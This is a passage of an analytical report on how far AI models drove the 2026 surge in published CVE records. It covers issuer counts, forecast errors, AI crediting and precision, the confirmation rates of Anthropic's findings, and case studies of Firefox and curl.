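Thor Lancelot Simon raised a related objection to Rescorla's paper on a mailing list in June 2004. In Simon's experience, the bugs one person finds are very often the ones that others are likely to find too. Rescorla replied that how often people independently rediscover bugs was an open question that needed more study.

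AI may make rediscovery more common, because thousands of people can now run the same few models on the same code. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public. Rediscovery rates measured when humans did the searching may therefore be much too low today.

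Public records are less likely than developers' own totals to count the same flaw more than once. If three companies find the same flaw, each can include it in its total, and anyone who adds up those totals will count it three times. Under the CVE rules, the flaw should get only one identifier.

### Sparse or plentiful

The size of the stock also affects how impressive a model looks. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares software containing 6 flaws with software containing 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of the problem in the first and makes no noticeable difference in the second. With the same ability and ten passes, the stronger model from the earlier example would find about 2 flaws in the first program and about 2,000 in the second.

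HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, argues that the security industry used to think flaws were rare because its tools found them slowly.

Lbath and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the surge of reports in 2026 will pass. Some practitioners expect it to end once AI models have searched existing code, which assumes that flaws are fairly sparse. Alex Gaynor, writing in July 2026, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, argue that fixing software bug by bug does not converge. Lbath and colleagues found no sign by October that flaws were running out in the code whose age they could establish. That doesn't settle the matter, because the heaviest searching had been going on for only a few months.

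The stock of flaws might never run out, partly because new code keeps adding to it. Suppose programmers add 40 flaws a year and the stronger model's yearly search of ten passes finds about a third of the flaws present. The stock eventually settles at about 119 just before each search, and each search finds 40. If a model that finds two thirds of the flaws replaces it, the yearly count jumps at first but returns to 40 as the stock settles at 60. The count is then the same for both models, although the better one leaves attackers 20 flaws instead of 79.

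In the long run, then, the count in this example measures how quickly programmers make mistakes. A model's ability shows up in the temporary jump after people start using it, when they are also likely to be spending the most on searching.

### What a usable measure needs

A researcher first needs a fixed rule for what to count, such as counting only CVE records rated High or Critical from the same group of issuers. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a change in reporting habits for a change in the number of discoveries.

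The count then needs a denominator. The best one would be search effort, measured in passes, tokens, dollars or hours of work, but CVE records contain none of these. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI to find flaws publish how many programs they searched and how many reports they made. Readers could then calculate how often a search succeeded and how often a report was right, but they would still need the cost of each search to compare models on a fixed budget.

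Code size is easier to obtain, but dividing the number of vulnerabilities by it does not correct for how much attention the code received. Ozment and Schechter counted 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of code added or changed in OpenBSD 2.4, compared with 8.6 in the original code. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and other security software, which may have led more people to look for flaws.

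A baseline shows what earlier searches of the same software had found. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, but people had already searched curl heavily, including with several AI scanners. One flaw there might be better evidence of ability than fifty in a program nobody had examined. But it might equally mean the new model was no better than the earlier tools, and the count isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

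Even a good baseline can mislead if something else changed at the same time. Suppose a group of firms gets access to a new model and its yearly count rises from 30 to 67. If the count for similar firms without access rose from 30 to 50 over the same period, access might explain only 17 of the first group's 37 additional records. The other 20 might come from older models, new reporting rules or more attention to security.

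Researchers can make this comparison between firms that got early access to a frontier model and firms that did not. But access may come with free usage credits, a deadline and a team told to look for flaws. Unless the firms without access search just as hard, the 17 records measure the combined effect of the model and the extra effort.

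## Vulnerability counts across the whole software industry

The broadest count includes every CVE record from every issuer. Epoch AI's dataset had 109,348 records for 2026 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. Analysts who looked at such counts in the spring disagreed about how much AI had contributed to them, partly because they chose different months and issuers.

### How quickly the total grew

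Lbath and colleagues used the CVE List as it stood on 31 October 2026. Issuers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, and every class of vulnerability contributed to the increase. Epoch AI uses the same list, and its totals for these periods differ by about 1%. Its monthly figures run to the end of November. The last column below leaves out records that had no usable severity score.

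| Month | All records | High or Critical | Share of scored records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 | 44% |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 50% |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 45% |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 51% |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | 47% |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 53% |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 55% |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 58% |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 61% |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 57% |
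| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 53% |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 51% |

November's total was only 1% higher than October's, after increases of 14% to 26% in each of the previous four months. The surge may be levelling off, but the slowdown may also be seasonal, since November was the slowest month of 2025. Figures for recent months also keep changing. The November total of 12,087 cited earlier came from an older version of the dataset that lacked more than 5,000 of the month's records.

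The year's total passed 100,000 in November, but the exact day depends on the source. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had 100,222 records on the afternoon of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. If November's records were spread evenly over the month, Epoch AI's total passed 100,000 around the 20th.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows a slower rise than Epoch AI's data, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, as reported in Greig's *Google* (2026). Google's January figure is 18% above Epoch AI's, and its August figure is 12% below. Google may define or date disclosures differently, and it counted August much sooner after the month ended. An early-September version of SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) had 10,536 records for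 August, 14% fewer than Epoch AI's August figure, which dates from December. The two sources' July figures differ by only five records. A count made soon after a month ends may therefore miss a substantial share of that month's disclosures.

### Are the new vulnerabilities more severe?

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. They used the issuer's score or, if there was none, a score from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. If neither existed, they used the National Vulnerability Database's score.

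A change in the mix of issuers could raise this share even if no issuer's flaws became more severe. Suppose one issuer rates 70% of its records High or Critical and another rates 30%. If each publishes half of all records, the overall share is 50%. If the first issuer publishes three quarters of them, the overall share is 60%. To adjust for this, Lbath and colleagues recalculated the shares using the 2025 mix of issuers for every period, and got 38% for 2023, 42% for 2024, 46% for 2025 and 57% for July to October 2026. The share still rose, so a change in who was publishing doesn't fully explain the increase. Without this adjustment, the share in Epoch AI's data fell from 47% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, so the choice of method can reverse the direction of a small change.

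The share has also fallen since the summer, from a peak of 61% in August to 51% in November, according to Epoch AI's data. About 9% of November's records still have no score, but even if all of them were High or Critical, the share would be only 55%. The share may have fallen because people searched for the worst flaws first, or because issuers with less severe flaws began to publish more.

The trend is different for Critical flaws alone. Trend Micro (2026) reported that the Critical share had roughly halved as the total grew. In Epoch AI's data, Critical records made up 9.5% of the total in 2024, 8.3% in 2025 and 10.7% in the first eleven months of 2026. Anyone citing a severity trend should state which ratings it includes, whose scores it uses and which months it compares.

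### The issuers behind the increase

The vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin made the best-known argument against AI as the cause of the early growth. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Gamblin counted 20,293 records from January to April, 6,420 more than a February forecast had predicted, and attributed the excess "almost entirely" to two issuers.

The first was GitHub, which hosts open-source projects and publishes security advisories about them. It issued 4,313 records in those four months, compared with 785 a year earlier. GitHub had expanded its team and was assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that previously had only GitHub's own numbers, which raised the count without any new discoveries. The second was VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other issuer has claimed. Its count rose from 26 records to 837.

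GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more records than in early 2025, which is 68% of the excess rather than almost all of it. Gamblin's claim is more accurate for growth since the previous year. Epoch AI has 15,941 records for January to April 2025, so the total grew by about 4,350, almost exactly what the two issuers added. Changes at the other issuers roughly cancelled out. Patchstack, which issues records for WordPress plugins, published 1,391 fewer and MITRE published 530 fewer, while the vulnerability database VulDB, the Linux kernel and the browsers Chrome and Firefox all had more.

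A total can therefore hide changes at particular vendors. Chrome's records rose from 52 to 252 and Mozilla's from 73 to 176, and Gamblin credited part of Mozilla's increase to its work with Anthropic. Patchstack's records fell by 1,391, far more than the two increases combined, and that drop has little to do with how well AI models find flaws.

Gamblin's data end in April, though, and most of the increase came later. The first eleven months of 2026 had 63,688 more records than the same months of 2025, and only about 7% of that increase had built up by the end of April. Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had worked through its old advisories, and projected about 10,800 records from GitHub and VulnCheck combined for May to December. Even if all of those had been additional, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase from May to November.

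The two issuers may have published far more than Gamblin projected. Lbath and colleagues attribute two thirds of the increase from January to October to six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. The total rose by 50,111, so these six added about 33,400 records and all other issuers added about 16,700, which equals 42% of the total count for those months of 2025. About two thirds of the largest issuers published more than the year before.

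Some of this growth came in large batches. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Google's analysts told Greig that many of the year's disclosures were from a few vendors, including Oracle and Totolink, a maker of router firmware.

Lbath and colleagues also divided the issuers into two groups. Records from vendors and projects, which mostly assign numbers to flaws in their own software, rose 2.8-fold from January–October 2025 to the same months of 2026, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as research firms and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' since 2022. Because vendors had always had access to their own code, Lbath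 and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery of flaws so far.

This is better evidence of a change in discovery than the overall total, because a vendor that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own product is usually fixing them as well. But the grouping depends on how the CVE Program lists each issuer, and a hosting service is grouped with the vendors even if other people wrote the code. If GitHub is in that group, its old advisories account for some of the 2.8-fold rise.

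### How far the forecasts fell short

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. In February 2026 it predicted a median of 59,427 records for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Computer Weekly (2026) reported that FIRST also considered 70,000 to 100,000 records "entirely possible".

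The often-repeated figure that early 2026 ran 46.3% above FIRST's forecast comes from Gamblin's comparison with a yearly forecast of 43,757, not the published median of 59,427. That lower forecast was below the actual total for 2025, so almost a third of the excess would have appeared even if 2026 had only matched the previous year. The count for January to April was only about 2% above a third of the published median. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives both the 46.3% and the 59,427, and a reader could easily assume that the percentage was measured against that median.

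In June, Gamblin and Éireann Leverett raised FIRST's forecast to about 66,000. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), they now named AI-assisted discovery as a main cause, alongside GitHub's growth and issuers clearing their backlogs.

If records were spread evenly within each month, Epoch AI's total passed the February median around 5 September and the June forecast around 18 September. It passed 96,000, a projection CISA published in late September, around 13 November. At November's daily rate, the total will pass the top of FIRST's original 90% interval around 20 December. If the interval was well calibrated, the total should pass the top in about one year in twenty.

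Gamblin's revised model used exponential smoothing, which projects a series forward by giving the most weight to recent values. It assumed that issuers would keep publishing much as they had up to April. It predicted 39,197 records for May to November, but issuers published 85,793. The backfilling that Gamblin described was already under way in April, so the forecast already reflected some of it. Something else must have changed after April, or the backfilling must have sped up a great deal.

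### Looking for a break in the trend

The number of CVE records has been rising for years, so a further rise does not necessarily indicate anything new. *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, by the security analytics company Empirical Security, examines when the growth rate changed by fitting a segmented Poisson model to monthly counts since 2017.

A Poisson model treats each month's count as a random number scattered around an expected value, λ. In the segmented version, the logarithm of λ follows a straight line that bends at some month τ:

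log λₜ = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ)

The last term is zero until month τ, so the expected count grows at rate *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it. If *b* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.02, growth rises from about 1% a month to about 3%.

To find the break, the analyst tries different months for τ, fits the line for each one, and keeps the month that makes the observed counts most probable. A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst also needs to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity. Empirical Security used the Bayesian Information Criterion for this:

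*k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *n* is the number of months, and *L* is the probability of the observed counts under the fitted model. The model with the lowest value is preferred. A break adds two quantities, its date and the change in slope. With about 113 months of data, a break has to raise ln(*L*) by more than 4.7 to be accepted.

Empirical Security found a break in the trend of vulnerability counts in October 2022, well before AI models could have found many flaws. It then examined the 100 largest issuers individually and found that 24 had recently begun publishing at an accelerating rate. The rest had held steady, declined, or, like VulnCheck, been accelerating since they began publishing.

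The method can easily miss a recent change at a small issuer. Suppose an issuer normally publishes 20 records a month and then publishes 30 in each of the last two months. Allowing for a break raises ln(*L*) by at most about 4.3, so the method still selects the model without a break, despite the 50% increase. After a third month at 30, the improvement could reach 6.5, which is enough to accept a break. Empirical Security wrote soon after the news of Mozilla's 271 flaws in one Firefox release, so its data probably ended before most of the year's growth, and its figure of 24 issuers is best read as an early count.

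Large issuers can have the opposite problem. In a simple Poisson model, a monthly count expected to be 4,000 should usually fall within about 125 of that number. Real counts vary much more because issuers publish in batches. The industry total, for example, rose from 3,009 in November 2025 to 5,432 in December. An analyst who doesn't allow for this extra variation may mistake an ordinary batch for a change in trend. Empirical Security acknowledged that irregular publishing is a problem for the model, which also assumes exponential growth that cannot continue for long.

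There could also have been a second break in 2026, after the one in 2022. Epoch AI's yearly totals grew by 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Another 40% increase in 2026 would have produced about 67,000 records, and the actual total passed that in September.

### Why the choice of issuers matters so much

In a footnote, Empirical Security criticised unnamed others for having "selectively picked" a set of issuers, combined them and declared an AI spike. Epoch AI's best-known graph fits this description. It counts only High and Critical records from 21 organisations. Seventeen are large vendors, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Oracle, and the other four are the open-source projects Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. Epoch AI chose organisations that make widely used software and had published at least 50 CVE records since 2020.

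Epoch AI first reported that these organisations' June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It later put the June total at about 1,550 and the July total at about 2,500. By then, issuers had scored and amended older records, which raised the pre-announcement peak from about 440 to about 490. The June total was therefore a little over three times that peak, and July's was about five times.

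Comparing the same month across wider samples shows where the large multiple comes from.

| Records counted | Highest month before April 2026 | July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issuers, all severities | 5,923 | 9,756 | 1.6 times |
| All issuers, High or Critical | 2,926 | 5,421 | 1.9 times |
| 21 organisations, High or Critical | About 490 | About 2,500 | 5.1 times |

Limiting the count to the 21 organisations makes a very large difference, while limiting it to severe flaws makes only a small one. In March these organisations published at most about 490 severe records, so all the other issuers published at least 2,436. In July the others published about 2,900, an increase of no more than about a fifth. The 21 organisations' severe records increased at least fivefold over the same four months. These figures are rough because the two series come from different versions of the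 dataset and March was an unusually busy month.

Empirical Security is right that we can infer little about the whole industry from such a sample. The 21 organisations also include most of the technology companies that were launch partners in Project Glasswing, which had the new model first. But the series avoids the problem that Gamblin identified. It includes GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products and leaves out VulnCheck, so neither issuer's catch-up work can explain the fivefold increase. The sample still includes the Linux developers, whose habit of numbering large batches of bug fixes adds some noise.

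Most of the remaining disagreement comes from when each analyst's data ends. Growth over the previous year was 27% in data up to April, about equal to what GitHub and VulnCheck had added, and 150% in data up to November. Gamblin's reading was reasonable for the early months, but extending it to the rest of the year would require evidence that backfilling continued on a much larger scale.

### More people were searching

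Epoch AI considers it almost certain that finding vulnerabilities has become easier, but warns that the spike may partly reflect greater interest in looking for them. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers goes further and attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching, as Cornelißen reported. Nobody can confirm his claim from the totals, because few records name the tool that found the flaw.

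The records contain some evidence that more people were searching. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different credited finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. The number of finders grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of records naming a finder grew by a factor of 2.1, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. AI tools may have enabled beginners to find real flaws, or publicity about AI may have attracted people who could have found them without AI tools.

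Lbath and colleagues also found that, from July to October 2026, High or Critical flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, depending on the software. These flaws had survived years of earlier searching, so their discovery suggests better methods or much greater effort. However, most of this increase reflected the overall rise in records. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could date only 2% to 3% of the flaws.

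The earlier example of 200 flaws of varying difficulty gives a rough estimate of how many more flaws extra people alone could find. Raising the number of passes from 10 to 26, a factor of 2.6, raises the number of flaws found from about 38 to about 60, a factor of 1.6. Credited records actually rose by a factor of 2.1. If real software resembles the example, each finder must also have searched harder or used better tools. But the example assumes that everyone searches the same program. If many of the newcomers searched software that hardly anyone had examined before, 2.6 times as many people could have found 2.1 times as many flaws without better tools.

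## Records that credit an AI system

Industry totals combine flaws that AI systems found with flaws that people found without them. Some CVE records name the finder, so researchers can try to separate the two by counting the records that credit an AI system. They find few such records, partly because most records don't name anyone.

### How an AI system gets credit

The CVE format has an optional credits field, where an issuer can give each contributor a role, such as finder, reporter, coordinator or tool. GitHub uses the same roles in its own advisories, according to its *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023). An issuer could list an AI system as the finder or as a tool, or name only the person who ran it. Researchers also check vendors' advisories and AI companies' lists of their own findings.

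In April 2026, VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found it in 75. Thirty-five of these described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in third-party integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, most often as a list of people "using Claude from Anthropic". None of the 40 gave the version of Claude, so the credits don't show whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview found the flaw. A few didn't mention Claude. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview detected CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, but the record credits only "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic".

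Many issuers leave the credits field empty. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, checked all 4,889 records that issuers published over two weeks and found credits in 46.9% of them. None of the 570 records from GitHub, the 438 from Microsoft or the 416 from Linux had any, while VulnCheck credited someone in 434 of its 473. For 238 of GitHub's records, the linked advisory publicly credited someone, but GitHub had not copied the credit into the record. The National Vulnerability Database has no credits field, so researchers who work from it won't see the credits that issuers do supply.

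The Linux developer Greg KH (2026) replied that most issuers don't fill in the field, partly because people argue over who deserves credit. GitHub, Microsoft and Linux are three of the six issuers behind most of the growth in 2026, so the credits field is useless for a large part of the increase.

### How many records name an AI system

Lbath and colleagues counted a record if its credit, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or its operator. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, more than an eightfold increase. But these records made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026.

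Records that credit an AI system account directly for less than 5% of the growth in CVE records since 2025. Their share hardly changed during 2026, while the monthly total almost quadrupled. If AI had caused most of that growth and issuers had always credited it, the share should have risen steeply. So either AI caused little of the growth, or most of its discoveries went uncredited.

We can't tell which is true from the empty fields alone. About 43% of the 2026 records up to October name a finder, or roughly 38,600. If these include all 2,290 records that credit an AI system, AI systems would account for about 6% of the discoveries with a named finder. If they also made 6% of the discoveries in the records that name nobody, their total would rise to only about 5,300.

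But the records without credits are not a random sample. The Next Web reported that Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws and that Microsoft attributed the surge to AI discovery. Yet none of the Microsoft records that Syed checked the following month named a finder. People who use an AI model may also put only their own names on a report.

Other AI discoveries never get a CVE record. Google's AI tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching a finished version of Chrome in May, as Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026) reports. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) mentions several hundred discoveries in projects that don't assign CVE identifiers.

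Some errors would make the count too high. Lbath and colleagues include records that credit an AI system's operator, so they could count a flaw that an AI company's engineer found by hand. For example, the record for CVE-2026-28386, a flaw in OpenSSL, credits two people at AISLE and one at Anthropic without describing what any AI system did. Akamai, a network security company, warns that issuers may assign CVE identifiers to false alarms from AI tools. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, complains that duplicate identifiers also inflate CVE counts.

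A change in the rules could also raise the count, even if AI labs' models were no better. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI labs issue records for some of the flaws they find, provided that people validate the findings and check for duplicates. A lab might then issue records for flaws that a small project would have fixed without one.

Lbath and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It almost certainly is, because these errors would have to affect a great many records to outweigh the missing credits.

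### What first-time finders can tell us

First-time finders' share of credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 70% in 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that finding vulnerabilities has become accessible to people without an established record.

However, a first-time finder may be experienced. Lbath and colleagues treat each name in a credit as a finder, and call it first-time if no earlier record since 2018 credits that name. A new company staffed by experienced researchers would qualify. So would someone credited for years in GitHub's advisories, the first time another issuer credits them in a CVE record.

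The newcomers may not have used AI either. Records that name an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, while issuers credited more than 10,000 different finders between January and October. Most newcomers therefore appear in records that don't mention AI, and nobody knows how many of them used it.

### From candidates to fixes at Anthropic

A credit doesn't show how many of a model's other reports were wrong. Anthropic (2026) publishes more information about this than most developers, on a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software from discovery to repair. The dashboard includes findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, but not the flaws that Project Glasswing partners found in their own software.

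| Stage | Who did the checking | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Only the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed | External security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | The same firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after assessment | The same firms | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without assessment | Nobody before the maintainers | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | Maintainers replied, but did not necessarily agree | 1,451 | 3,635 |
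| Fixed | Maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The firms had confirmed 90.8% of the findings they assessed by May and 94.2% by November. People more often cite 90.6%, a figure from Anthropic's May update that covers 1,752 findings the model had rated High or Critical. The firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, confirmed that 1,587 of these were real. They agreed with the High or Critical rating for 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%). The model was much better at recognising real flaws than at judging how serious they were.

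Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, objected to the larger numbers, calling the model's own severity estimates "Mythos grading Mythos". Ottenheimer also pointed out that the 90.6% described the 1,752 assessed findings, not all 23,019 candidates. Ottenheimer acknowledged that Anthropic's update distinguished the two but argued that the press had confused them. Jericho had made a similar complaint in April, when Anthropic supported its claim of "thousands" of severe flaws with checks on 198 reports.

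Ottenheimer was right that the candidates were unproven. Anthropic nonetheless used the assessed findings to predict that nearly 3,900 of its 6,202 High or Critical candidates would be confirmed. The estimate is fair only if the firms assessed a representative sample.

Between May and November, the firms assessed about 4,500 more findings and confirmed almost 96% of them. That rate makes it less likely that they had assessed the most convincing findings first. But the newer findings may have come from better models, and five sixths of all candidates still had no outside assessment in November.

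Ottenheimer's preferred comparison, 75 fixes out of 23,019 findings, is also misleading. It compares fixes for only High and Critical flaws with findings of every severity. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about only 530 High or Critical flaws, and maintainers could not have fixed flaws they hadn't heard about.

Confirmation by a security firm is also a fairly lenient test. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' confirmed findings include flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can be stricter. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos Preview scan in which the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and the curl team accepted only one, although he found few false alarms in the scan overall.

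Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as High or Critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity also doubted the confirmation rate because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). These counts are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic withdraws an entry even when someone edits the details and the finding gets a new hash, and many real flaws were still waiting for a fix.

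The number of reported flaws needs more caution. Anthropic's dashboard describes all 5,087 reports as disclosed vulnerabilities, but 63% went to maintainers without an outside assessment, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The total was higher in October, before Anthropic discovered that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates.

Few of these discoveries had reached the public record. By 2 November issuers had assigned 230 CVE identifiers to Anthropic's findings, equal to less than 4% of the number of flaws the firms had confirmed, and some of the 230 were still unpublished. The findings also had 503 GitHub advisory identifiers, but one flaw can have both kinds. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some fixed the flaw without publishing one.

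### How often other systems are right

XBOW, a company that builds an AI system for attacking web applications, submitted almost 1,060 reports to bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published in June 2025, gives the outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
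| Not applicable | 36 |

Lbath and colleagues count the first three groups, 72% of the 886 reports, as genuine. This includes duplicates, which belong in a measure of precision because they describe real flaws. Only 49% of the reports described a genuine flaw that nobody had reported before. The 72% may also be too low, because programmes marked some real flaws as informative when their rules excluded that type.

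The companies that owned the software judged XBOW's reports, which makes the result more independent than a developer's own assessment. But XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, so the 72% measures the system and its human reviewers together.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, has a better record, but on far fewer reports. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 82 of Big Sleep's 87 reported flaws by October 2026, so at least 94% were probably real. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy said a human expert checks each finding before Google reports it. Google's public list includes only findings that passed this check, so outsiders can't calculate how often Big Sleep itself was wrong.

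AISLE discloses less about its reports. It states that maintainers accepted all of its first 100 or so CVE findings, but a finding normally needs some acceptance before it gets a CVE, and AISLE doesn't say how many reports failed. A summary of a conference talk by AISLE's Krivka and Vlcek (2026), in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, gives a false-positive rate below 5% and more than 500 verified flaws, of which 133 had CVE identifiers. Outsiders can't check the rate without the total number of reports.

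AISLE also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 identifiers, according to its account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). This is impressive, but the figure measures AISLE's share of that year's known discoveries and doesn't account for any false reports it sent to OpenSSL.

High precision is no longer unusual. Lbath and colleagues cite a security firm that confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. In another test, researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, in a published harness, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. Anthropic's 94.2% is therefore good evidence that most of its findings are real, but not that its models are better than others at finding flaws.

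### Why nobody can count the misses

A system can raise its precision by reporting only the flaws it rates most likely to be real. Suppose one system reports 10 flaws in a program, all of them real, and another reports 110 in the same program, of which 100 are real. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 91%, but the second found ten times as many real flaws.

People can check every report, but they can't count every flaw a system missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software. Later discoveries can only prove that a system missed something. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes six flaws that AISLE found within days of two other companies' tools finding none. Those tools missed at least six flaws and could have missed many more.

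### Who gains from the credit

Security companies use these counts to attract customers and investors. On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard and that it had raised $75 million in new funding. XBOW claimed in its leaderboard article that programme owners had confirmed every submission, but its figures included 245 reports marked informative or not applicable. AISLE warned in early 2026 that companies were tempted to lead with big numbers, and by June it was advertising that it had found more than twice as many curl flaws as the nearest AI security platform.

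Other people have reasons to leave AI out of a credit. A researcher may want personal recognition, or may worry that a maintainer who has received many poor AI-written reports will ignore one that mentions a model. Incentives to credit AI and incentives to omit it push the count of AI-credited records in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

Even an accurate credit may name a company whose success depends on more than its AI model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, attributed the company's results to conventional programs that verify each finding, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. AISLE describes its system as "model-agnostic", meaning it can run on different companies' models. If AISLE switched to a better model and its CVE count doubled, the records would still credit AISLE, and outsiders could not tell whether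 the model or the software around it had improved.

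## Firefox, the Linux kernel and curl followed over time

A credit rarely identifies the model that found a flaw, but a program's maintainers often know who searched it, when and with what. Three projects have published enough to follow their flaw counts through 2026: Mozilla's web browser Firefox, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and curl. Each project counts flaws differently, so the trend within a project is more informative than a comparison of totals between projects.

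### Firefox

Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had been looking for security bugs in Firefox for years, by hand and by fuzzing. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026 and 423 in April, more than in all of 2025.

Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs fixed in April, and Firefox 150 included the fixes for all 271. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of those also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, another third came from other AI models, and the rest came from older techniques such as fuzzing. In total, Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 of April's fixes, or 73%. Without them, Mozilla would still have shipped about 115 fixes, four to six times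 the usual monthly number for 2025.

Mozilla's earlier attempts at AI code review, with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised too many false alarms. The results improved once a model could write and run its own test cases and discard any suspected bug it couldn't reproduce. In February Anthropic reported a first set of flaws to Mozilla. After fixing them, Mozilla's engineers built a harness on top of their fuzzing system and used Opus 4.6 to look for more. They ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to one file, and added steps to remove duplicates and pass each bug to an engineer. When Mythos Preview became available, they could swap it into the same pipeline.

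Commenters on *Firefox* (2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, argued about what this proved. One objected that Mozilla had given no baseline. Another replied that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws fixed in Firefox 148, compared with 271 for Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. The first answered that the two models should have searched the same code under the same conditions. That objection is sound, because the 22 flaws seem to date from before Mozilla built its pipeline. The twelvefold difference would then reflect both a better model and a better harness, and Mozilla credits both.

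April's fixes allow a closer comparison because the other models ran in the same pipeline. Mythos Preview found about eight times as many of the flaws fixed that month as those models did. Mozilla did not publish how many runs each model had, so extra search effort may explain part of the gap. But Opus 4.6 had already searched some of the code, so Mythos Preview had to find flaws there that Opus 4.6 had missed.

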